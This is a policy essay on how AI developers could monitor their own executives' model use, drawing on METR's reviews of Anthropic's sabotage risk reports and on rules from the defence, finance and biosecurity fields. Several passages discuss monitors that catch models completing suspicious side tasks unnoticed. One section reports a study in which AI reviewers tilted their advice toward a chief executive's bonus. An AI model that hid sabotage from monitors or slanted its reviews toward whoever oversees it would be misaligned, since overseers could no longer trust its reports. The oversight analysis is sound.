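For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied an unredacted report and an internal critique, and key employees answered questions. Anthropic also filled in an "assurance checklist", a set of statements that METR expected its assessment to depend on. METR published the questions but couldn't publish the answers. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report or the documents behind it, a question about Anthropic's staff rather than its models.

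The review process changed the report. METR raised six significant issues and 17 minor ones in an earlier draft of its review, and three significant and nine minor ones in the final version. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but thought Anthropic might be overconfident about how reliably monitoring would catch a model's bad reasoning.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 followed in March 2026. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and showed METR the five passages it had cut from the report's public version. METR thought all five cuts were reasonable, although it wanted some of the information in one of them made public. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it objected to the evidence. Anthropic had relied mainly on a small staff survey to show the limits of what the model could do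 on its own, and METR didn't think the survey would reliably catch dangerous new abilities.

Reviewers with private access can also learn of errors that a public reader would miss. Anthropic tested whether the model could complete a suspicious side task unnoticed, but told METR that the tests had methodological problems and that the model's true score was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the report's other experiments.

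In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in the February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion. The section relied partly on a staff survey, and METR criticised the survey's small sample and framing.

METR's October review of the August report is the most relevant to monitoring. METR agreed that the risk from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do much harm rather than because of safeguards or training. It also doubted that Anthropic's method would have detected a high risk. The private version of the report contained real examples of worrying behaviour and how the monitors had responded. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news article on METR's access, reports that METR read these examples and concluded that the monitoring was weaker than the public material suggested.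 METR recommended that Anthropic publish four of the redacted items and let testers attack the monitoring system end to end. Anthropic could have blocked or cut the review but did neither.

These reviews are good evidence that METR will disagree with a company that gives it access, but they provide little evidence about leadership because METR was reviewing the models.

### METR staff inside Anthropic

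In September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to a broader arrangement, in which outside evaluators would have ongoing access like an employee's. They would assess models and also "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments." If a company had promised to monitor everyone, that would include checking whether it monitors its executives.

Anthropic announced the first such team on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have company computers, desks in the office and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the risk of misaligned AI.

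Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in predefined categories. Anthropic has the final say on whether something falls into one of them. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified and what level of access it received. Other evaluators are on lower tiers. On the lowest, Anthropic decides what evaluators see, and they need its approval to publish.

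The information Anthropic doesn't normally share includes customer data, material covered by lawyer-client privilege, and details of model architecture, though it can approve exceptions for architecture. 春夏冬 explains that Anthropic considers architecture details rarely relevant to risk and especially damaging if leaked, since METR also works with other developers. An information barrier also separates the six from the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

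The published terms don't mention leadership's records. METR gets the same access as the risk assessment team, so it can probably read an executive's sessions with a model, but only if that team can. The privilege exclusion could also remove more from an executive's records than from an engineer's, because executives deal with lawyers more often. A company might legitimately claim privilege over a session in which an executive prepared for a lawsuit, but someone other than the executive should decide which sessions qualify.

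METR's presence may help more because employees can talk to its staff than because its staff can read files. Tips expose far more workplace fraud than audits do, and an employee who noticed an executive avoiding the log could now mention it to someone in the office who doesn't work for the company.

### How independent METR is

A month before the announcement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too close to Anthropic, had too few staff, and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that accounting rules would treat an auditor as conflicted if they had lived with or dated the people under audit.

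METR's funding raises fewer doubts about its independence. Anthropic doesn't pay METR for this work, and METR takes no donations from AI companies or their staff, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Its income comes from individuals, charities and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. METR does accept model access and usage credits from developers, which it needs for its research. Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic also uses as an evaluator, is less independent financially because Anthropic pays it directly. Anthropic says a pooled fund or a government should eventually pay for such work, but neither arrangement exists yet.

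Gyges's point about authority still stands after the October announcement. Anthropic describes the arrangement as voluntary, and under the published terms METR cannot order a change or stay if the company wants it gone. The new publication rights give Anthropic more reason not to end the arrangement, because METR could tell the public what had happened. But this is a weaker restraint than the one on legislators, because a company can gradually reduce access by refusing individual requests.

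Other developers have promised less. Altman backed Amodei's proposal in September, but OpenAI had not announced plans for embedded evaluators by 19 October, IT之家 reported. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December to propose how governments could support embedded teams, including their funding, access and independence.

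### What the law requires

IAPS says California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI require frontier developers to plan for risks from internal use and to report on their safeguards and any remaining risk.

SB 53, which California passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, and how it secures unreleased weights against theft or alteration by "internal or external parties", which implicitly includes executives. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives a summary of the company's assessments of internal-use risk, but not the logs behind them. The company sends the summary every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

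SB 53's incident reporting rule wouldn't cover much of the misuse an executive might commit. Theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if the access was unauthorised and resulted in death or injury. A founder with standing permission who copied a model for private use would probably not trigger a report. The law's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so it doesn't cover an executive who uses a model to read a rival's messages.

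The duty to comply with a published framework may be more useful. If a developer wrote in its framework that it logs and reviews the chief executive's model use, breaking that promise could violate state law, and the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. Anthropic's passage about controls that reach the CEO creates no such duty because it is a recommendation to the industry, but a commitment to those controls in Anthropic's published framework would.

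New York's RAISE Act, amended to follow California's approach closely, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, against California's usual 15 days, and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The Act doesn't require developers to give that office their records of staff use.

The EU code is more specific about insiders. Companies that sign it agree to check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who could reach unreleased weights, train staff to recognise insider threats, monitor access on devices that store the weights, and review at least every six months who has permission to use them. A company can use other measures if they achieve the same aims. The phrase "employees and contractors" may leave out a founder who is neither. The code makes senior management and a board committee, or another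 independent body, responsible for overseeing risk, but those are duties to supervise others. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025.

In September 2026 several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic describes it as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. That description doesn't mention executives or which records an evaluator could demand.

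| | Does it name executives? | Does it require logs? | Who outside gets access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Only in its whistleblower rules | No general duty to log staff use | State officials get summaries and incident reports |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Not as people to monitor | No general duty to log staff use | A state office gets reports |
| EU code | As supervisors of risk | Monitoring of access to stored weights, but not of every model session | The EU's AI Office gets safety documents, and the Commission can demand more |
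| White House accord, as Anthropic describes it | No | No | Evaluators, on unstated terms |

Of these, the Commission's power to demand documents comes closest to what the test of control requires. That power comes from the EU's AI Act, not the code. An official could ask for a list of accounts exempt from monitoring, and the company's chief executive couldn't simply refuse, but the official would first need a reason to ask.

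### Whistleblowers

An insider can supply that reason. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act, to the attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

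The channel's rules require the company to share reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least every quarter, but not with an officer or director whom the report accuses. This useful exception is the clearest provision in any of these laws for a case in which the suspect is in charge.

SB 53's special whistleblower protection doesn't cover many of the people who might notice an executive's misconduct. Suppose a chief executive's assistant sees the boss using an unlogged account to run an unreleased model. The assistant wouldn't be covered because they don't manage safety risks. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the authorities, but using an unlogged account may not break any law. SB 53's special protection also excludes contractors, including the tens of thousands who have rated Anthropic's models.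 New York's general whistleblower law protects many independent contractors, and EU whistleblower rules cover contractors, shareholders and board members.

SB 53 protects employees who report to certain recipients, but METR isn't one of them. Anthropic encourages staff to talk to the embedded team, but unless another law protects them, employees who do so are relying on the company's goodwill.

Staying anonymous is also harder in a closely monitored company. An employee who gathers evidence leaves a record of searches and opened files. OpenAI reportedly uses a version of ChatGPT to look for people who leak to the press. If executives can order such a search, they may be able to identify the person who reported them. Logging everyone's activity can therefore protect leaders from exposure unless someone else controls searches of the log.

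Contracts can also stop people from speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit paperwork to take away shares that departing employees had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. SB 53 now bars contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports.

### Confidential reports to regulators

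IAPS has proposed a standard report that would satisfy the Californian, New York and European rules at once. A developer would write one whenever it began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, arguing that the use was safe. The report would cover misbehaving AI and insiders separately, with indicators of means, motive and opportunity for each.

A company could use those headings to report on its own people. Means would include what the model could help an insider do with its safeguards off. Opportunity would include how many people can use the model without safeguards and whether anyone reviews their sessions. Motive is the hardest to report, though a company could describe its vetting without discussing individuals. If a regulator asked for each answer by rank, the answers would show whether executives were exempt.

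IAPS intends the insider-threat indicators mainly for regulators, so a company could list its unmonitored accounts without revealing to a thief which employees to bribe. A regulator can also compare companies and ask why one reports no exceptions to monitoring. But the company chooses what goes into the confidential report, so an executive who kept an account out of the log could also keep it out of the report unless the regulator can inspect some of the underlying records.

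### Secrecy and verification

From August to October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It had access to unreleased models' test scores, internal training metrics and researchers who could explain them. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, so other readers have to rely on METR's judgment of it. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

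A committee of the British House of Commons asked about the redactions. In a reply dated 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, declined to give the committee the unredacted report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Parliament therefore knows METR's conclusions but can't check most of the reasons for them.

The same work shows why outside access is useful even on those terms. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from numbers in that version that one indicator implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it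 plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, although METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low. Only someone who had read both versions could tell that the public statement, though accurate, gave a calmer impression than the private one.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra, who works at METR, accepts that outsiders will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but doesn't want outsiders to have to trust their scientific judgement as well. Published evidence also lets outsiders evaluate the evaluators, because they can't tell a careful investigation from a friendly one if they see only the verdict.

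Outside readers add a security risk, because every new organisation that holds a developer's secrets gives attackers another target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys for public models in March, and in May probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

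These reasons for secrecy are stronger for some information than for other information. A training method loses its value once a rival reads it, but disclosing whether the monitors sample the chief executive's sessions gives away very little. METR already has the right to describe the access it received, so it could report whether it was able to check how the monitoring system treats the chief executive, without quoting any prompts. If Anthropic had refused to let it check, METR could report that too.

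## How to build monitoring that covers everyone

Outside evaluators can report that a company's monitoring misses its executives, but only the company can fix that. It has to find out who has power over its models, record what they do, and give the records to someone who can act on them. Other industries already do parts of this. Acharya and Delaney recommend that AI developers learn from security practice in nuclear and biological research, and American rules for defence contractors, investment advisers and pathogen laboratories show how controls can cover senior leaders.

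### List every privileged account

The company starts by listing every account that can read model weights, change a training run, use a model with its safeguards off, approve someone else's request to do these things, or alter the logs. It then adds people by position, including founders, board members and controlling shareholders, because even those who have no access now may be able to get it by asking.

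The company must choose whether to list everyone with privileged access or only those who have used it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) faced a similar choice when it decided which of an investment adviser's people had to report their personal trades. Its rule, explained in *Investment Adviser Codes of Ethics* (2004), covers staff who have access to sensitive information about clients' trades, whether or not they have looked at it. Some firms had wanted to include only employees who had obtained such information. If advice is the firm's main business, the rule presumes that every director, officer and partner is covered. An AI developer could likewise presume that every leader has privileged access until someone shows otherwise.

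The rule also presumes that shares held by close relatives in the same household belong to the person who has to report. The equivalent in an AI company would be to count sessions that an assistant runs for an executive as the executive's own.

Some founders and investors don't need access at all. The US rule for defence contractors, *§ 117.7 Procedures* in the Code of Federal Regulations, provides a way to exclude such people. The contractor's senior management official must pass a government investigation and qualify for access to classified information. The contractor must also list its majority owners and anyone else with authority to influence its management, and the government must agree to the list. Each person on the list must then either qualify for access or be formally excluded by a board resolution, with a copy sent to the government.

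That resolution has to state that the person will have no access to the company's classified work and holds no position from which they could harm it. A board could honestly say this about a passive investor, but not about a founder who sets research priorities. An AI developer could offer its leaders the same choice between being monitored and giving up the access and influence that make monitoring necessary.

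Laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens follow a similar rule. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 73.7 Registration and related security risk assessments* bars a private company from registering to hold them until the US attorney general has assessed anyone who owns at least half of the company, manages its work with the pathogens, or manages the people who have access to them. A founder with 30 percent of the shares and no such role wouldn't be assessed. The government largely exempted its own institutions from this part of the rule, since government bodies and public universities don't need an assessment of whoever controls them.

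These precedents support vetting leaders, but vetting is weak evidence of what someone will do afterwards. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends that AI companies repeat background checks periodically and whenever someone's access changes significantly. Companies should use the list of accounts to trigger those checks and to decide whose model use gets the closest review.

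### Log all model use by default

If logging is on by default, it covers the chief executive without anyone having to add them. The simplest place to record sessions is on the servers that run the model, because every request passes through them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission takes a similar approach with companies that handle classified information. Its *Insider Threat Program for Licensees* calls for monitoring user activity on any classified computer system, so the requirement applies to users regardless of seniority.

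Near-complete logging seems feasible. According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), OpenAI reports that a model monitors about 99.9 percent of its internal coding traffic, with a review delay of 30 minutes. But a company could reach that figure while exempting its leadership. If twelve executives each had 40 sessions a week at a company with two million sessions a month, they would account for about 0.1 percent of the total. The company could leave them all out and still truthfully claim 99.9 percent coverage.

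The company also has to decide what to record. *Metadata* means facts about a session other than its text, such as the time, account, model, permissions and files opened. If the company keeps metadata for every session, it can make narrow exemptions for the text.

Employee privacy is one reason to exempt staff from monitoring. People ask models about their health, their families and their complaints about work, and data protection law in Europe limits how much of this an employer may collect and read. In Germany, the works council, which represents staff, has a say over technology that monitors employees. US labour law protects workers who organise, so a company that searched their prompts for talk of a union would risk breaking the law. A company can keep the exemption narrow by giving staff a separate tool for personal questions, with no access to company systems or unreleased models, and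 leaving its text out of the log. Reviewers of the work log should also have written instructions to ignore private matters and union activity. Some private material will still end up in the work log, and some misuse will move to the personal tool.

Labour law gives companies less reason to exempt executives from monitoring than to exempt other staff. The US law protecting workers' right to organise generally excludes managers, and German works councils don't represent senior executives. Data protection law still covers executives, but their access to dangerous systems makes it easier to argue that monitoring them is proportionate.

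Lawyer-client privilege protects legal advice from disclosure, and a company can lose it by showing the advice to the wrong person. An executive preparing for a lawsuit has good reason to keep a session about it away from ordinary reviewers. The company can seal the session's text and let a lawyer retained by the board decide whether the claim of privilege is valid. In the United States, privilege over a company's legal advice normally belongs to the company, so its executives can't use it to keep the text from the board's lawyer. This review costs money and takes longer, and a false claim may hide misuse for a few weeks. Reviewers could still check the metadata to see whether the session had opened a model's weights.

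The custodian could seal the text of sessions about merger talks until the company announces or abandons the deal, with a fixed date for reconsidering the seal if neither happens. A reviewer who must open a session earlier would go on a restricted list and lose the right to trade in the companies involved. The SEC notes that investment advisers commonly keep such lists. The remaining drawback is that reviewers may discover misuse only after the deal is done. An executive could also label unrelated sessions as merger work, so the reviewer should check a sample of the sealed sessions once the seal ends.

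### Choose a custodian whom leaders can't dismiss alone

A log of the chief executive's sessions is little use if the person in charge of it could be fired for opening it. The company can address this in several ways.

| Custodian of leadership's logs | Who can dismiss them | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Head of security | Chief executive | Would have to investigate the boss |
| Head of internal audit | Board | Directors may owe their seats to the chief executive |
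| Outside law or accounting firm | Board, under a contract | Wants the company to renew the contract |
| Outside firm whose dismissal needs an independent body's consent | Board and that body together | Slower to replace if it does a bad job |

Internal audit is a company's own team for checking its controls. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose that this team report directly to the board and examine logging, access and the powers to override controls. It could use company staff, outside specialists or both. Outsiders are usually more independent, but using them exposes more of the company's secrets. If the directors can say no to the chief executive, an in-house audit head supported by outside specialists seems a sensible compromise. If the chief executive controls the votes that elect the board, the company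 needs the last option in the table.

Defence contractors are only a partial model for monitoring that covers everyone, because the senior management official is subject to the rules but also appoints the officers who run security and the insider-threat programme. The rules compensate with outside checks by government reviewers, who can arrive unannounced, interview employees in private and ask for personnel and security records.

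The pathogen rule gives the overseer better protection. A laboratory must name a *responsible official* to ensure that it follows the rules, and it can't replace that person without the government's approval. If the official leaves, the laboratory may keep working with the pathogens only if it appoints another government-approved official. An AI developer could copy this by making its leaders' access to weights and unreleased models lapse whenever the custodian's post is empty. An executive who forced the custodian out would then lose the access that the custodian was monitoring.

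The servers should send each record, as they create it, to storage that the company's administrators can add to but not edit. Each record can include a *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from the record before it. If someone changes record 500, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in record 501. The custodian keeps a separate copy of the latest fingerprint, so nobody can recalculate the whole chain without being detected. The fingerprints expose tampering with existing records but not sessions that the servers never recorded, so the custodian should also compare the number of records with the number of requests the servers handled.

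#### If the custodian takes the executives' side

A custodian who works with executives for years may start to excuse them. The company can reduce this risk by appointing each custodian for one fixed term, barring them from later jobs there, and having a second person recheck some of the sessions they cleared.

Someone other than the custodian needs to review the custodian's own model use. Investment advisers have the same problem, since personal trading reports normally go to the chief compliance officer, who trades too. In a footnote to its 2004 release, the SEC said it expected most firms to have another person review that officer's reports, though it did not require this. The SEC exempted firms from the reporting requirement if only one person would have to report, because that person would be reporting to themselves.

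An automated reviewer could also favour whoever it is told is its boss. So and Imas (*Loyalty Capture*, 2026) asked eight AI models for investment advice in 5,757 trials. The models were given the same facts about a fictional company, but they were told they reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. In some trials the company was $30,000 short of the profit target for the chief executive's $250,000 bonus, and cutting research or marketing would close the gap.

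Models that reported to the chief executive recommended cuts 8.1 percentage points larger when the bonus was at risk. The increase was 3.5 points for models reporting to the board and 4.3 points for those reporting to the auditor. Reporting to the chief executive therefore added about four points, but the difference from the auditor alone was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Three of the eight models showed no significant effect. The test also concerned business advice, not log review, and newer models have since surpassed the ones it used.

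This evidence is modest, but acting on it takes almost no effort. Developers should tell the model that reviews executives' sessions that it works for the custodian, and should remove names and titles from the sessions before it sees them. The result for the auditor suggests that a better reporting line may reduce the bias without removing it. The custodian should therefore test the reviewer by giving it pairs of identical sessions, with one labelled as an engineer's and the other as the chief executive's.

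Even with all these measures, a custodian and a second reader could both side with management. Recusal is the only narrower exemption that helps with this. A custodian with a personal tie to an executive passes that executive's sessions to someone else, which means the company has to share its secrets with one more person.

#### If the log attracts spies

A log of everything executives ask a model would contain research plans, acquisition targets and personal secrets, so anyone who reads it becomes an insider. Martin and Mercer warn that insiders are most dangerous when a foreign intelligence service or criminal group recruits and directs them, and someone with access to this log would be an obvious person to recruit.

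Gomez and colleagues describe several ways to limit what auditors can take away, including tiered access, isolated rooms for viewing sensitive material, and limits on how long auditors have access and how much they can retrieve. Similar limits on the log could allow a reviewer to open only one assigned session at a time and prevent them from searching the whole log. A wider search would need a second person's approval, as access to the weights does.

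The company could also delete the text of routine sessions after a year, keeping the metadata and the text of anything a reviewer had flagged. This leaves less to steal, but an investigator who gets a tip two years later may find only the metadata. Congress's workplace office had the same problem after it destroyed old harassment files.

#### If the log exposes whistleblowers

An employee who wants to report an executive may first use a model to check the facts or draft the complaint, which leaves a record in the log.

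A narrower exemption would keep the reporting channel off company devices and out of the log, and ban searches meant to identify someone who made a protected report. The SEC made a similar exception in its 2004 rule for investment advisers. It had proposed that advisers keep records of employees' reports of violations, but dropped the idea after firms argued that the records would discourage reporting, particularly in small organisations. Advisers still have to record the violations and any action they took in response.

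Defence contractors must also tell all their staff about government hotlines they can use instead of the company's own channels. An AI company could advertise an outside channel in the same way. A spy could use an unlogged channel to send out secrets, so the channel should accept short written reports but not large files. Even with an outside channel, an executive may guess who complained by considering who knew about the misconduct.

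### Require two people, with no executive override

Some actions are too dangerous to review only afterward, such as copying or opening a model's weights, changing how a model is trained, using a model with its safeguards off, and switching off a log. Each should need approval from a second person, whoever makes the request.

For an engineer, the second person can be a trained colleague, but for an executive it must be someone whose job and pay the executive doesn't control, such as the custodian or an independent director. A director who doesn't understand a technical detail can ask a specialist, but that specialist shouldn't report to the person making the request.

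The software has to enforce the "no override" policy. No account, including the administrator's, should be able to waive the second approval. Changing this rule should require two people, one of them from outside management, and a waiting period during which the board is notified. Otherwise an executive could turn the rule off, copy the model weights, and turn it back on before anyone checked.

Training needs additional controls because a harmful change may look like ordinary research. Forethought suggests that several people review all the code used to develop a model and that different teams control different stages of the work. Developers can also fingerprint the weights as soon as training ends, keep copies of the fingerprint in several safe places, and regularly check the weights against them. This would reveal changes made after training, but not during it.

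Forethought also raises the more radical option of not training models that lack guardrails. That would remove the risk of an executive misusing one, but testers would lose a tool for measuring what a model can do.

#### The president's sole authority

Nuclear weapons are the best-known example of two-person control, and the U.S. president is the best-known exception to it. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) describes a rule meant to ensure that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act" on a nuclear weapon. Yet the president alone can order its use. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president may ask for advice but needs nobody's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. Officers must obey it if it is legal. If they doubted its legality, consultation and a changed order would be more likely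 than a refusal.

Dumbacher writes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that President Truman introduced the president's sole authority over the use of nuclear weapons to limit what his generals could do after the Second World War. Since the 1960s, special locks have also stopped people from using the weapons without authorisation. These measures protect against a rogue officer but not against an unwise president. A founder who reserved all access to her model's weights for herself would create the same gap, even if she did it to stop staff from stealing them.

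Speed is the main argument for letting the president decide alone. Missiles from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and some analysts think that would leave the president less than ten minutes to decide. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, describes a trade-off between "always" and "never". A state that wants to be certain its forces will always carry out a lawful order may accept a greater risk of unauthorised use of the weapons.

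That argument covers an incoming attack much better than a first strike, when a president would often have time to consult, yet the exception has applied to both for decades. In a poll Dumbacher cites, 61 percent of Americans were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority. Members of Congress have proposed limits on first use, but she thinks the proposals are unlikely to pass.

An AI executive has a much weaker claim to act alone, because emergencies rarely require someone to copy the weights or retrain a model within ten minutes. But someone may urgently need to stop something, such as an agent that has escaped its limits or an account that an attacker has taken over. One person should be able to shut down a model or cut off access, but restarting the model or restoring access should require a second person.

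The Air Force allows people to break its two-person rule when an emergency immediately threatens people or a weapon, and it states that war exercises don't count. A company's exception should be just as specific, with an alert to the custodian whenever someone uses it and a review the next day. Even with this exception, an executive may have to wait for the next approver on the rota if the first is asleep, and occasionally the wait will cost the company money.

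### Decide how many sessions to read

Suppose the company's 12 executives each have 40 model sessions a week, or 480 in total. A reviewer who reads a random 10 percent would read 48 sessions. At 15 minutes each, that would take 12 hours, or about a day and a half of work.

The reviewer has a 10 percent chance of reading at least one misuse session if there is one that week, a 41 percent chance if there are five (1 − 0.9^5), and an 88 percent chance if there are twenty.

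Random review is therefore decent at catching habits but poor at catching a single serious act. The company can improve the odds by always reviewing sessions that include a high-risk action, such as a request for weights, a change to training, use without safeguards or an attempt to alter the log. If 20 of the 480 sessions include one, the reviewer reads all 20 plus a random 10 percent of the other 460, for a total of 66 sessions and 16.5 hours.

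How much this helps depends on how often misuse involves an action on the list. If each misuse session has a 60 percent chance of including a listed action, the reviewer misses a session only when it includes none (40 percent) and is not drawn at random (90 percent). The chance of both is 36 percent.

| Misuse sessions in the week | Random 10% (12 hours) | All high-risk sessions plus 10% of the rest (16.5 hours) |
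|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 64% |
| 5 | 41% | 99% |
| 20 | 88% | Nearly 100% |

The extra four and a half hours help most when the misuse is a single act, which is also the case that matters most for theft of weights. But they don't help if the misuse involves nothing on the list. An executive who used a model to plan the removal of a troublesome director might need no weights or special permissions, and the odds of catching it would then be those in the first column. This is a reason to keep the random sample even after adding the triggers.

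If the reviewer recognises only half of the misuse sessions they read, the chance of catching at least one of five such sessions falls from 41 to 23 percent under random review, and from 99 to 85 percent with the triggers. Fifteen minutes may also be far too short to review a session in which an agent worked all night, so the reviewer would need a model's summary to decide which parts to read.

The company should draw the random sample separately for each executive, so that no one's records go unread for weeks by chance. It should also keep the draw secret, since an executive who knew that this week's sample was complete would know when they could misbehave unobserved.

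At a company with 3,000 employees who used models as often as the executives do, reading 10 percent of everyone's sessions would take 3,000 hours a week, or 75 full-time reviewers. The practical way to treat people equally is to have a model screen everyone's sessions by the same criteria, and to have people read more of the sessions of anyone with privileged access, whether a vice-president or a junior engineer.

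### Fix the consequences in advance

A board that discovers misconduct by a successful chief executive will be tempted to treat it as a special case. It is easier to agree on penalties before anyone knows who will face them. For example, anyone who uses a model with its safeguards off without approval, whether an engineer or a founder, might lose privileged access that day. If someone tries to copy model weights single-handedly, the board might also have to appoint an outside investigator and decide by a deadline whether to dismiss that person.

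The company must decide how much of this happens automatically. Suspending a chief executive from all work over one alert would be reckless, since it may be false. Suspending only their access to weights and unreleased models does less damage, and the custodian can do it without waiting for the board. This penalty also works on a founder whose voting power makes dismissal unrealistic, provided the founder can't order the access restored.

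Written penalties should also appear in executives' contracts, or the company may have no right to withhold a bonus. The SEC's 2004 rule doesn't set penalties or require firms to describe them, although the SEC noted that many firms described them to help employees understand the consequences of a violation.

Making a leader personally responsible for the system can add some pressure. A defence contractor's senior official can't delegate accountability for the facility, and must certify to the government in writing each year that the company has inspected its security, corrected the problems it found, and briefed the other leaders. An AI company's chief executive could sign a similar statement that no leader had unlogged access. The statement would carry more weight if it went to a regulator, because the company's own board may be reluctant to punish a false one.

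### Publish the number of exemptions

Every exemption described here could grow until it hid what the monitoring was meant to expose. Publishing the size of each exemption makes that growth visible. IAPS recommends that developers tell regulators roughly how many employees and contractors have each kind of access, with separate figures for using a model, retraining it and accessing its weights. The count should include people with access to older models that are still dangerous.

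For symmetric monitoring, the company would break down these figures, and the number of people with safeguards-off access, by leadership, other staff and contractors. It would also report the number of sealed legal and merger sessions, emergency uses of the two-person exception, and exemptions with no end date. It should include zeros, because readers can't tell whether a missing figure means that there were no exemptions or that nobody counted.

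If a company with twelve executives reports that one was under investigation, journalists will soon work out who it was. IAPS accepts that employment and privacy law may limit such statistics. The company could publish the number of exemptions for leadership as a group, and give the details of investigations only to the custodian and a regulator. The public would then know less about misconduct than about access, but this seems justified because it avoids casting public suspicion on an innocent person.

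The defence rule shows how to keep individual exemptions narrow. A contractor that wants a waiver must explain in writing why it can't reasonably comply, identify alternative measures and propose how long the waiver should last. The waiver has no effect until the government approves it. An AI developer has no government agency to approve its exemptions, so an independent director or the custodian would have to do it.

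### Test the system from an executive's account

The last step is to test whether the monitoring works on senior staff. Laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens must run a drill or exercise at least once a year to test their security plans and correct the flaws they find, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Drills and Exercises Guidance*. An AI company could run a similar yearly drill using an executive's real account.

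The custodian and one independent director authorise the drill in writing, and the executive agrees to take part. Nobody else knows, including the security team. The company puts dummy files in place of the weights, so that a failure does no harm. From the executive's account, a tester then tries to:

- open the weights without a second approval
- approve the executive's own request
- start a model with its safeguards off
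- delete the record of these attempts
- repeat them through an assistant's account

The software should block and record every attempt. Testing how staff respond is harder. The tester, posing as the executive, might call the engineer on duty and say that a deal worth billions depends on getting the files within the hour. An engineer who refuses has passed, and the company should thank them publicly. If the engineer gives in, the fault lies mainly with a system that let one frightened person release the files. The custodian should also measure how long it took someone outside management to hear about the attempt.

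Announced drills are safer and cheaper than secret ones, but people behave better when they expect a test. It is probably best to start with an announced drill to find the obvious faults, then run unannounced ones. Forethought recommends making the tests as realistic as possible and having testers try both to plant a secret loyalty in a model and to obtain a model without guardrails. IAPS would add scenarios in which a foreign intelligence service helps the insider.

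An executive caught stealing weights could claim to have been running a drill, so the custodian must hold a written authorisation, with start and end times, before any drill begins. The authorisation also protects an honest tester whose activity looks exactly like a crime.
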